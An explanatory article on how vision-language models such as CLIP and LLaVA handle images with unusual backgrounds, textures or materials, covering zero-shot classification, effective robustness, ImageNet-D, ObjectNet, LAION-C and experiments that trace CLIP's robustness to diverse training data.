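# Robustness of vision-language models to changes of background, texture and material

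## Vision-language models and images unlike their training data

A vision-language model is a neural network trained on images together with text. It can name the main object in a photograph, describe the scene or answer a question about it, and it is usually right about ordinary photographs of familiar things. Its accuracy can fall, sometimes steeply, when a familiar object appears in an unlikely place, is covered in an unlikely pattern or is made of an unlikely material. The size of the drop depends a good deal on where the test images came from.

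Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, used an image generator to make pictures of everyday objects in places where they seldom occur. One shows a bench in a swimming pool, which CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision-language model from OpenAI, labelled "swimming trunks". To choose the test images, Zhang and colleagues kept only those mislabelled by a group of models, called surrogate models, that included this CLIP model. Before that selection, it labelled 95.79% of the generated background pictures correctly, so the bench example shows that such errors occur but is not evidence that they are common.

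### Zero-shot classification

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and the two kinds of vector have the same length, so an image and a sentence become comparable. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Training runs in batches of N pairs, with N = 32,768. A batch allows N × N pairings of an image with a text, and only N of them are real. Each update pushes up the cosine similarity of the real pairs and pushes down that of the N² − N false ones. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

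$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

Nothing in this task mentions classes, and nothing in it singles out the main object of a picture. Any feature of an image that helps to match it with its caption lowers the training error. Classification comes afterwards, as a second use of the same two encoders, and it needs no further training. That is why it has the name zero-shot classification. The steps are these:

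1. The image encoder turns the picture into a vector v.
2. For every class on a list, the user puts the class name into a template such as "A photo of a bench.", and the text encoder turns the sentence into a vector t_k.
3. The program computes the cosine similarity s_k between v and each t_k.
4. It divides each s_k by a constant τ, the temperature, whose value comes from training, and converts the results into probabilities. The class with the highest probability is the answer.

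$$p_k = \frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

Suppose the list has three classes and the picture shows the bench in the pool. The similarities below are invented for illustration, and 1/τ is set to 100, the maximum that Radford and colleagues allowed during training.

| Class | Cosine similarity (invented) | Similarity × 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| bench | 0.24 | 24 | 12% |
| swimming trunks | 0.26 | 26 | 88% |
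| ladle | 0.15 | 15 | below 0.01% |

A similarity gap of 0.02 has produced a confident wrong answer. If "swimming trunks" is removed from the list, "bench" wins with a probability above 99.9%, although the image vector has not changed. Every accuracy figure therefore depends on the label space, the list of answers from which the model must choose, and two tests of the same images with different lists measure different things.

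The wording of the template also affects accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train most earlier classifiers, has one "crane" class for the machine and another for the bird. Single words are also rare as captions in CLIP's training data. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet from the "A photo of a" template alone, and another 3.5 from averaging the text vectors of 80 templates. Their best model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, a network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet examples. The term "zero-shot" slightly overstates this result because, as Radford and colleagues acknowledge, they repeatedly consulted full validation sets while developing the model.

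The pool may explain the label "swimming trunks". The image encoder compresses the whole scene, water included, into one vector, and captions of swimming pools presumably mention swimwear more often than benches, so the pool may have moved the vector closer to the wrong sentence. This explanation is plausible, but a single picture cannot confirm it. The encoder may instead have misread the bench's shape, or the generator may have drawn an odd bench.

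### How LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 take in an image

A multimodal language model answers in free text, so it has no built-in list of classes. It still needs an image encoder, and the encoder is often CLIP's own. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built LLaVA by joining CLIP ViT-L/14 to Vicuna, an open language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and produces a vector for each. Zero-shot classification uses only one summary vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA takes the grid of patch vectors, Z. A matrix W then converts each of them to the length of Vicuna's word vectors:

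$$H = W \cdot Z$$

The language model receives the resulting sequence H alongside the words of the question and processes both in the same way, as if the picture were extra words.

Liu and colleagues trained this arrangement in two stages, keeping the image encoder frozen in both. In the first stage, they trained only W on 595,000 images with captions, so that the frozen language model could use the image vectors. In the second, they trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions, descriptions and reasoning about images. A text-only version of GPT-4 had generated these examples from captions and lists of object positions.

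Later versions of LLaVA keep the same layout but change the components. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, switched to the CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder for 336 × 336 pixel images and replaced the single matrix with a small two-layer network. The encoder divides each image into a 24 × 24 grid of 14-pixel patches, which gives 576 vectors. The network converts each vector from 1,024 numbers to 5,120, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024). The output length depends on the language model, and is 4,096 with the smaller Vicuna 7B, as in the set-up of *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026). Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, report that LLaVA-NeXT has the same 336-pixel CLIP encoder. LLaVA-OneVision replaces CLIP with SigLIP, another encoder trained on images and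 captions, as *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) records. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes a successor that uses an encoder named RICE-ViT. Results for "LLaVA" are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the version.

*MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes its vision components from an earlier system, BLIP-2. A larger CLIP-type encoder, the ViT-G/14 of EVA-CLIP, feeds an extra network, the Q-Former, which condenses the many patch vectors into fewer. One linear layer then turns the Q-Former's output into a prompt for the language model, Vicuna. Only this layer was trained, first on about 5 million image-text pairs and then on some 3,500 longer descriptions. The successor, *MiniGPT-v2* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), has no Q-Former. Its EVA encoder reads images of 448 × 448 pixels, and the system joins every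 four neighbouring vectors into one and passes the results through a linear layer to LLaMA-2-chat 7B.

The frozen encoders matter most for robustness. In the original LLaVA and both MiniGPT models, training on conversations does not change what the encoder extracts from an image of a bench in a pool. If the encoder discards the evidence of the bench, the language model can only guess from the rest of the scene. But LLaVA does not necessarily repeat CLIP's mistakes, because the patch vectors may preserve information about the bench that the summary vector has almost entirely lost.

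*Visual Instruction Tuning* includes a demonstration using a picture of a man ironing on a vehicle in city traffic. When asked what was unusual, LLaVA described a man ironing clothes on the back of a minivan. When asked in a fresh conversation what was happening, it described the man as on top of an SUV, "holding a portable ladder" and seemingly ironing. Only the first question implied that something was unusual. One picture can't establish how accurate the model is, but it does show that the wording of a question can change the description of an odd scene.

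### Covariate shift, nuisance factors and spurious features

Let x stand for an image and y for its correct label. P(x) is the probability of meeting a given image, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label once the image is known. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, state the usual definition of covariate shift, with "tr" for training and "te" for test:

$$P_{tr}(x) \neq P_{te}(x), \qquad P_{tr}(y|x) = P_{te}(y|x)$$

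Under covariate shift, the images change but the rule that connects an image with its label does not. A bench in a pool is still a bench, even if training images rarely showed one there. The correct label is available to the model, but the model misses it. Lin and colleagues use the term semantic shift for the appearance of new classes, where the training and test sets share no labels. A classifier trained only on benches and ladles, for example, has no correct label to give a theremin.

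The second equation implies that a model that had learned P(y|x) correctly for every possible image would lose no accuracy under covariate shift. Real networks learn an approximation, which is close to the truth for kinds of images that are common in the training data but may be inaccurate for others. The accuracy drop therefore measures how poorly the approximation extends to images unlike the training data.

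The maker of a test has to check that no other class on the list also fits the image before counting other answers as errors. For example, a picture of a bench in a swimming pool also shows a swimming pool. If "swimming pool" were one of the classes, both "bench" and "swimming pool" would be defensible answers.

A nuisance factor is a property that can change without changing what the object is. Background, texture, material, lighting and viewpoint are nuisance factors for most object classes. A spurious feature is a cue that correlates with a class in the training data but does not define it, such as snow for polar bears. Background is a nuisance factor for polar bears in any dataset because it is not part of what makes an animal a polar bear, but snow is a spurious feature only in datasets where most polar bears appear in it.

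Spurious features survive training because they help the model make correct predictions. Suppose a model is unsure what object a picture shows. The visible shape favours "bench" over "swimming trunks" by 20 to 1, while a pool in the background favours "swimming trunks" by 50 to 1 (the numbers are again invented). If the two cues are independent within each class, the odds multiply, giving 50 to 20, or 2.5 to 1, for the trunks. This calculation improves accuracy on data like the training data, because the background is informative exactly when the object is hard to make out, but it produces errors on a test set that puts benches in pools. CLIP does not do this calculation explicitly, but any training method that rewards correct matches also rewards an approximate equivalent.

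Radford and colleagues thought zero-shot classification might offer some protection, because a model that never trained on ImageNet should not be able to use patterns that hold only in ImageNet. They add in a footnote that a zero-shot model can still exploit spurious correlations that its pre-training data share with the test data. The association between pools and swimwear, for example, holds across the web and probably in life, so their argument gives no reason to expect CLIP to be free of it.

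A change of background, texture or material alters the scene in a picture, and the result can be a sharp image that was not designed to fool any model. Noise and blur, by contrast, degrade the pixels but leave the scene unchanged. An adversarial perturbation is a change, often too small to notice, computed to make a model fail.

### Background, texture and material

Background is where the object is, texture is the pattern of its surface, and material is what it is made of. Zhang and colleagues prompted their image generator with "A backpack in the wheat field" to vary background, "A knitted backpack" to vary texture and "A backpack made of leather" to vary material.

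The first of these prompts is meant to leave the backpack unchanged. The other two both alter its surface, and the difference between them is slight. Knitting is a pattern, but it is also a way of working yarn, so a knitted backpack differs from a leather one in material too. Viewers recognise leather in a photograph largely by its grain and sheen, which are surface properties. *ImageNet-D* counts "painted" as a material, though paint can cover wood, metal or plastic without changing what lies beneath. A photograph records light from surfaces, so a change of material reaches the model only as a change of appearance.

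An object's texture can change while its material stays the same, as when polka dots cover a canvas bag. Changing the material usually changes the texture too, because it is hard to turn canvas into glass and keep the look of the surface. A new material may also change the object's shape, because glass does not sag as cloth does. When a model scores differently on "texture" and "material" images, the cause may be the particular words on the two lists rather than two separate abilities.

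"Texture" also has a narrower meaning in experiments that give an object the surface of another class, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. These experiments report shape bias, the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. A knitted backpack can't be used to measure shape bias this way, because its knitted surface doesn't correspond to another class.

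### Why "out of distribution" is hard to establish

An out-of-distribution image is one of a kind that was rare or absent in a model's training data. For an ImageNet-trained network, anyone can check this by searching the available training photographs for, say, benches in swimming pools. Radford and colleagues collected CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs with a list of 500,000 search queries, accepting up to 20,000 pairs for each. OpenAI released the model's code and weights but not these pairs, so it is much harder for outsiders to determine which kinds of image were rare or absent.

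On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits and one of the easiest tests in machine learning, zero-shot CLIP scored 88%, less than a simple statistical classifier that works on raw pixels. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for images resembling those digits and found almost none. This is about as firm a case of out-of-distribution failure as the literature on CLIP offers, because they examined the data directly instead of inferring from the errors that such images were rare. They concluded that CLIP's training was meant to get around the problem of brittle generalisation by including so much data that everything might count as familiar, which they called "a naive assumption".

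"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" also checked for test images that had leaked into the training data. Across 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2%. The overlap seldom changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the largest gain found was 0.6 points. The paper notes that the team could not measure how many duplicates its detector missed among 400 million images, and that many of the "overlaps" in one video dataset were plain black frames. The check also doesn't show whether test images differ in kind from the training data, since a photograph with no copy there can still resemble many training images.

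For multimodal language models, it is also unclear which training data to consult, because the data come from several sources. LLaVA's include the 400 million pairs used to train its CLIP encoder, its own captions and conversations, and all the text used to train its language model. A bench in a pool might be absent from the conversations but present among CLIP's images and described in the language model's text, in a news story about a flood. Many newer systems disclose none of these sources, and Lin and colleagues point out that most mainstream models are either closed or open only in their weights. They also argue that the older kind of out-of-distribution test, which used classes missing from a closed list, does not in principle suit models trained on web captions, because these models have no closed list, their concepts overlap, and nobody can verify that a class was missing. Their own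 definition is based on objects that are incidental to a scene or atypical in form.

Researchers without access to the training data sometimes rely on human judgement that a scene is unusual. This is reasonable, but people base that judgement on the world, while odd pictures attract attention on the web and may be over-represented there. Researchers also use the model's own errors. Lin and colleagues describe recent work that labels an image out-of-distribution when a classifier gets it wrong and in-distribution when it gets it right. This suits a safety system meant to flag likely errors, but it is circular as evidence about robustness, because images chosen for models' failures will show that models fail, whether or not the images were rare in training. The bench in the pool was selected for its test set in a similar way, using the errors of surrogate models, and CLIP's training data may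 contain many pictures like it or none.

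## Comparisons with earlier networks on standard test sets

CLIP gained its reputation for robustness mainly on five test sets that predate it. Researchers built them to test how well ImageNet-trained networks handle pictures that differ from ImageNet's photographs. All five use ImageNet classes, so researchers can test these networks without retraining them.

| Test set | What differs from ImageNet | How its makers collected it |
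|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Almost nothing, by intention | They repeated ImageNet's original procedure, with small differences in the crowdsourcing |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches instead of photographs | They gathered sketches online to match the classes and size of ImageNet's validation set |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes | They gathered existing images from the web |
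| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs from 200 classes, often of odd scenes | They downloaded labelled images from Flickr, DuckDuckGo, iNaturalist and other sites, and kept those that a ResNet-50 misclassified |
| ObjectNet | Background, rotation and viewpoint of real objects | They had 5,982 workers help to collect pictures with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |

ImageNetV2 was meant to repeat the ImageNet test, and people do about equally well on both. But most networks trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). Even a slight change in how people choose the photographs can lower these networks' accuracy.

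ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch partly test robustness to changes of texture and material. A sculpture of a dog has the surface of stone or bronze, and a pencil sketch has no colour and shows little of the fur's texture. But artists also simplify outlines, leave out the surroundings and exaggerate whatever makes the subject recognisable, so a score on these sets reflects many changes at once.

Of the standard test sets, ObjectNet comes closest to testing cases like a bench in a swimming pool, because it shows real objects against backgrounds that the photographer did not choose to suit them. The rotation of the objects and the camera angle also vary. If a network fails to recognise a chair lying on its side in a bathroom, the cause may be the background, the chair's position or the camera angle, and the overall score does not separate these causes.

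### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) explains why comparing two models only by their scores on a shifted test set is misleading. The higher score may only reflect better accuracy in general. For example, one model might score 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model leads by one point on the shifted test because it is a better classifier in general, but it is less robust to the change in images, losing 14 points where the first loses 5.

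Their measure, effective robustness, therefore asks how far a model exceeds the score that its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f))$$

Here f is the model, and β(x) is the typical accuracy on the shifted images for ImageNet-trained networks whose ImageNet accuracy is x. A model with ρ = 0 is as robust as those networks usually are. A model with positive ρ does better on the shifted images than is typical for those networks at the same ImageNet accuracy, though it may still be less accurate there than on ImageNet.

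Taori and colleagues fitted β as follows:

1. They took 78 standard networks, trained on ImageNet without any special measure to improve robustness.
2. They measured each network's accuracy on both test sets. Where the shifted set covers fewer classes, they used only the ImageNet images of those classes. For ObjectNet this means the 113 classes that it shares with ImageNet.
3. They converted every accuracy p into its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). On this scale, the step from 90% to 95% is longer than the step from 50% to 55%, which suits a quantity that cannot exceed 100%.
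4. They drew the best-fitting straight line through the resulting points.

The procedure works because the points lie close to a line. The fit had an r² of 0.95 on ObjectNet and 1.00 on ImageNetV2, where 1 is a perfect fit. Even when an old network and a much newer one differ greatly in architecture, their ImageNet scores alone predict most of the difference in their scores on the shifted test sets.

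*ImageNet-D*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports that ResNet101, a network trained on ImageNet, scored 67.66% on ImageNet and 32.34% on ObjectNet. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 67.95% and 54.87%. CLIP's lead was 0.29 percentage points on ImageNet and 22.53 on ObjectNet.

For the full calculation, β has to come from more than one network. The same results cover 17 ImageNet-trained networks, from VGG11 to ViT-B/16, and a straight line through their logits gives

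$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x) = 1.03\,\mathrm{logit}(x) - 1.52$$

None of the 17 lies much more than two points from this line. The three CLIP models that Zhang and colleagues tested are far above it:

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | β from the line | ρ, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 67.66% | 32.34% | 31.9% | about 0 |
| CLIP RN101 | 62.48% | 42.89% | 27.0% | about 16 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.06% | 43.67% | 28.4% | about 15 |
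| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 54.87% | 32.2% | about 23 |

The exact values are somewhat uncertain because Zhang and colleagues do not state which classes their ImageNet column covers. It probably does not cover all 1,000, because they give DenseNet-161 an accuracy of 66.99%, while *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) lists a network of the same type at 77.3% on the full validation set. If the column covers the 113 shared classes, the comparison is the one that effective robustness requires. *ImageNet-D* also does not state whether CLIP and the other networks chose from lists of the same length. A difference of this kind could shift ρ by some points, but it would have to be large to account for 23.

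A model with a high ρ is also not necessarily useful. Taori and colleagues tested networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations on neighbouring video frames, which look nearly identical to a person. These networks had an average ρ of 6.7 points on one of the two video sets, but their accuracy on the worst frames was on average 8.5 points lower than that of the same networks without this training. The training had made them less accurate overall, and ρ rose because β fell more than their shifted accuracy did. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a training method produces.

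### The CLIP results of 2021 and later encoders

Before CLIP, hardly anything had raised effective robustness (ρ) on natural photographs. Taori and colleagues examined 204 models and found that methods designed to protect against noise, blur or adversarial perturbations gave little or no protection when the photographs came from a different source. Only larger and more varied training data helped across several test sets, and it did not help reliably. Among accurate networks, the main exceptions on the natural sets were a ResNet152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, with a ρ of 2.1 points, and a group of networks trained on a billion Instagram images, with 1.5. A ResNet101 trained on 300 million images from Google's internal collection had a ρ slightly below zero. Gains on ImageNet-R were much larger, up to 29.1 points for a model with extra training data, so some models were already well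 above the line on that test set before CLIP.

CLIP was the first model to narrow the robustness gap on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Fang and colleagues reported that it lost 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, half of the usual 12. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, gave the reduction in the "robustness gap" as up to 75%, a claim that describes the most favourable case.

OpenAI also offered an explanation, which it called the "cheating hypothesis". It proposed that networks trained on ImageNet learn patterns specific to that dataset, so their ImageNet scores overstate how well they perform on other images. Zero-shot CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, so its ImageNet score should be representative of its performance elsewhere.

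To test how adapting CLIP to ImageNet affects its robustness, OpenAI trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors using ImageNet's labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven robustness test sets did not improve, so the gain was specific to ImageNet.

The experiment supports the hypothesis and also affects how to interpret ρ. Suppose that such training raised CLIP ViT-B/16's ImageNet score by 10 points but left its ObjectNet score at 54.87%. On the line above, β would rise from 32% to about 45%, and ρ would fall from about 23 points to about 10. Part of CLIP's effective robustness therefore arises because it was not trained on ImageNet, which keeps its ImageNet score, and therefore β, lower. This cannot explain the whole advantage, because about 10 points would remain and because CLIP ViT-B/16 scores higher on ObjectNet than all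 17 ImageNet-trained networks. The best of them, a vision transformer with 72.14% on ImageNet, reached only 34.79% on ObjectNet.

CLIP-type models trained on data other than OpenAI's undisclosed set also have this advantage. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) compared models trained on several collections of web images and captions, some with only 12 or 15 million pairs. For every architecture, the zero-shot models were the most robust on the five test sets. Further training on ImageNet lowered their robustness but left a significant part of it. Based on retraining experiments, Fang and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to the variety of the training images.

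*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that its encoders outperform the original SigLIP in zero-shot classification at every model size. Google DeepMind trained them on a more diverse mixture of data and changed the training method in several ways. Higher accuracy alone does not show that these encoders are more robust, because β rises with ImageNet accuracy, so they should score better on ObjectNet anyway. β is also less certain for the most accurate encoders. The 17 networks above, which were used to fit the line, range from 56.85% to 72.14% on ImageNet, and estimating β for a model at 85% means extending the line well beyond them.

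Scores for multimodal language models are also not directly comparable with those of the other models. Zhang and colleagues list LLaVA-1.5 at 78.66% on ObjectNet, far above CLIP ViT-B/16. In their main experiment, however, the multimodal models chose between only two class names, the correct one and a wrong one. If Zhang and colleagues used the same procedure on ObjectNet, random guessing would have scored 50%.

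### Tests built around older networks

All five sets were designed with ImageNet-trained networks in mind, and ImageNet-A's images were selected using one such network, ResNet-50, as a surrogate model. Taori and colleagues found that the relationship between ImageNet and ImageNet-A accuracy bends sharply at exactly ResNet-50's level of accuracy. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, which is chance for 200 classes. Above that level, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Because of the bend, Taori and colleagues had to fit β in two pieces, and Fang and colleagues left ImageNet-A out of some of their comparisons.

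This pattern suggests that ImageNet-A is difficult largely for ResNet-50 and weaker networks. Swag, a test of common-sense reasoning in text, also left out questions that existing models could answer. When it was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later BERT, a new kind of language model, scored 86%. CLIP's success on ImageNet-A is real, but some of it may arise only because CLIP makes different mistakes from ResNet-50. Selection can also put CLIP at a disadvantage, as in CounterAnimal, a later set of animal photographs whose makers chose backgrounds on which CLIP's accuracy fell.

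The objection to the other four sets, which did not come from one network's errors, is that their images may be familiar to CLIP-type models. Sketches, paintings, cartoons and toys are unusual by ImageNet's standards but common on the web, usually with a caption that names the subject. A CLIP-type model may have seen thousands of drawings of dogs during training, in which case ImageNet-Sketch tests it on a familiar kind of picture. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that test sets defined by style overlap with LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million web images and captions. To test whether this overlap explains the scores, researchers have retrained models without the similar images.

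The objection is weaker for ObjectNet. Workers helped collect its images specifically for the test, following instructions that randomised the backgrounds and angles, whereas the images in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch came from the web. Web collections must contain many photographs of household objects in untidy rooms and at odd angles, so this kind of image isn't new to CLIP. But there is no reason to think they contain whole genres that match ObjectNet as closely as web drawings match ImageNet-Sketch. Some of ObjectNet's labels may be wrong, but Taori and colleagues note that Borji, who raised the problem, still found a substantial accuracy drop after allowing for it.

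CLIP may recognise a chair from behind because it generalised or because it had seen many such chairs. The difference matters little to someone who only wants to know whether it will recognise the chair, but it matters a great deal for predicting how the model will handle a picture unlike those it has seen.

### LAION-C and the saturation of older benchmarks

Li and colleagues set out to make images that would be new even to a model trained on the web. They mainly criticised ImageNet-C, for years the standard robustness test, which adds noise, blur, simulated weather and digital artefacts to ImageNet photographs. They searched the LAION collection for these distortions and easily found examples. Recent models also average near or above 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, with little decline as the distortions get stronger. This suggests that the benchmark is saturated, meaning that most good models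 score so well that it no longer separates them. Li and colleagues argue that high scores on ImageNet-C may show exposure to the distortions rather than an ability to handle new ones.

Their replacement, LAION-C, has six artificial distortions at five levels of strength:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
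- Vertical Lines redraws the image as short, bent strokes.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with circles, stars and squares.
- Stickers pastes on small patches cut from other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.

LAION-C applies its distortions to 273 photographs in each of 16 broad classes, such as "bird" and "chair", which gives more than 130,000 images. To check that it is further than ImageNet-C from the web data, each set was compared with LAION using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two collections of image vectors lie, based on their averages and spread. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. The vectors came from a CLIP-trained encoder, so the distances show how unusual the images are in one such model's representation, which is arguably what matters here.

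Li and colleagues also treat the difficulty of LAION-C as evidence that it is out of distribution. This argument is less convincing, because they adjusted the strongest level of each distortion until either people or a standard vision transformer performed at chance, so the difficulty was partly a design choice. A picture with most of its content covered is hard for reasons that have nothing to do with the training data.

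Scores on LAION-C vary widely between models. A ResNet-50 with 81.2% on ImageNet scored 19.9% on LAION-C, while the best network, a very large vision transformer called EVA-G, scored 67.5%. Two multimodal language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. Nineteen people took the same kind of test in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to view each image. The best of them scored 55.2%, and the average was 47.0%. In studies from a few years earlier, people had scored far higher than every network on distorted images.

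These results are evidence against the suspicion that web-trained models are robust only to what they have already seen. They are less informative about CLIP in particular, because all the CLIP-type encoders in the published table had received further training on labelled ImageNet images, so none was a zero-shot classifier, and Li and colleagues did not calculate effective robustness. Among models with almost equal ImageNet scores, those with CLIP-type training did not consistently score higher on LAION-C. One vision transformer that began as a CLIP-type model scored 85.4% on ImageNet and 36.4% on LAION-C, while another, which had trained on a larger set of labelled ImageNet images, scored 85.5% and 47.1%. The second model divides its input into smaller patches, which may help with distortions of this kind, so this comparison does not prove that CLIP-type training reduces robustness.

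None of LAION-C's six distortions puts an object in a new place or makes it from a new material. Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines disturb texture, but they do so across the whole picture, in a way that does not occur with real objects. The original background stays in place, so the results are hard to apply to cases such as a bench in a swimming pool. At the strongest level of Stickers, the patches hide about 92% of the object, yet some models still answered correctly. Li and colleagues think these models used the bits of background left visible. A model can therefore score better on LAION-C by relying on background, which could also make it mislabel a bench in a pool.

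## Training experiments that isolate the source of CLIP's robustness

OpenAI changed several things at once when it built CLIP, so tests of the finished model can't show which change made it robust. To find out, researchers have trained smaller models that differ from one another in a single respect, such as the captions or the choice of images.

### Five candidate causes

Fang and colleagues considered five differences between CLIP and an ordinary ImageNet-trained network that might explain CLIP's high effective robustness:

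- Training-set size: CLIP's is roughly 300 times ImageNet's.
- Training distribution: the web data contain different kinds of images, in different proportions.
- Language supervision in training: a caption can describe much more of a picture than a class label does.
- Prompts at test time, such as "A photo of a bench."
- The contrastive loss: this is the name for CLIP's training rule, which matches images with their captions.

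They ruled out training set size based on earlier work. Taori et al. and Miller et al. had each trained networks on random subsets of a training set. Smaller subsets lowered accuracy on both the ordinary and the shifted test, and the results stayed on the usual line relating the two accuracies. This finding applies only when the size of the training set changes but the mix of images doesn't. A larger web collection usually also adds new kinds of images, which changes the distribution.

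### Captions and labels on the same photographs

To test language supervision, Fang and colleagues needed photographs with both class labels and ordinary captions. Many of ImageNet's pictures came from Flickr, and a 2011 ImageNet release listed their web addresses, which the team used to retrieve the titles, descriptions and tags that Flickr users had written. A picture labelled "payphone", for example, has the title "A Phone Call at Night" and the tag "phone". The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, a little over a third of ImageNet's training set. For 94% of them, the text includes the name of the class.

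They then trained models with the same image encoder, CLIP's version of ResNet-50, either on the captions with the contrastive loss or on the labels as ordinary classifiers. All accuracies are percentages.

| Training on ImageNet-Captions | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
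| Labels, 40% of images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Labels, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

When trained on all the images, the network that learned from labels was far more accurate than the one that learned from captions. Robustness has to be compared at similar ImageNet accuracy, so the relevant label-trained networks are those trained on 30% and 40% of the images. Judging by these two, a label-trained network with 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet would score about 25% on ImageNetV2, 12% on ImageNet-R, 4% on ImageNet-Sketch and 7% on ObjectNet. The caption-trained model scores slightly below these estimates on every set except ObjectNet, where it scores about two points higher.

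Fang and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model follow roughly the same trend and that neither comes close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. The ObjectNet lead is small but may not be due to chance, because smaller subsets of the captions gave a similar lead. It did not appear when the team replaced the Flickr text with template sentences that only named the class, so free text may help a little on ObjectNet. The training recipes are another possible cause, since the two kinds of model were trained with different optimisers and for different numbers of epochs.

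Half a million captions may also be too few to teach a model much about language. The team therefore took the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captions, and trained a new image encoder to match it. With the text encoder frozen, ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve.

### Robustness with very little language

ImageNet-Captions shows that adding captions to ImageNet's photographs does not reproduce CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues also ran the opposite test. They took a collection on which CLIP training does produce extra robustness, YFCC-15M, and removed most of the language. YFCC-15M contains 14.8 million Flickr photographs with English titles or descriptions. The procedure was:

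1. They started from an encoder trained on the photographs alone with SimCLR. This method makes two altered copies of each picture, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the encoder to give the two copies similar vectors and other pictures different ones.
2. They searched the captions for the names and synonyms of ImageNet classes. If a caption matched exactly one class, its picture received that label. This gave 1,694,125 labelled pictures, 11.4% of the collection.
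3. They discarded the text and trained the encoder on these labels as an ordinary classifier.

The labels were rough and very uneven, with one picture in the rarest class and 280,351 in the most common. Even so, the classifier reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions of YFCC-15M reached 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

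The label-trained model that used 60% of ImageNet-Captions, whose photographs come from ImageNet, scored higher on ImageNet than the YFCC models, at 41.2%. Yet its accuracy averaged only 17.0% over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, or 14.2% with ImageNet-A included. It was a ResNet-50 and the YFCC models were vision transformers, but Radford and colleagues had found that architecture made no difference to the robustness of their CLIP models.

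Prompts affected accuracy but not robustness. Fang and colleagues tested more than a hundred combinations of templates, class names and synonyms on a trained CLIP model, including templates made of random words. Some combinations raised effective robustness, but only by making the model much less accurate. Mixing CLIP's predictions with random guesses produces the same rise. The contrastive loss did not explain CLIP's robustness either. SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, three methods that learn by comparing images with one another, gave little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet images.

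Changing the training images was therefore the only intervention with a large effect, and Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness almost entirely to a more diverse training distribution. They have good evidence that the images matter but weaker evidence that diversity is the reason, because YFCC-15M differs from ImageNet in other ways. People selected ImageNet's pictures to illustrate particular classes, while Flickr users uploaded whatever they liked. To isolate diversity, an experiment would have to compare training sets of equal size and similar origin that differ in how many kinds of scene they contain. CLIP was also trained on 400 million images rather than 15 million, so the results may not hold at its scale.

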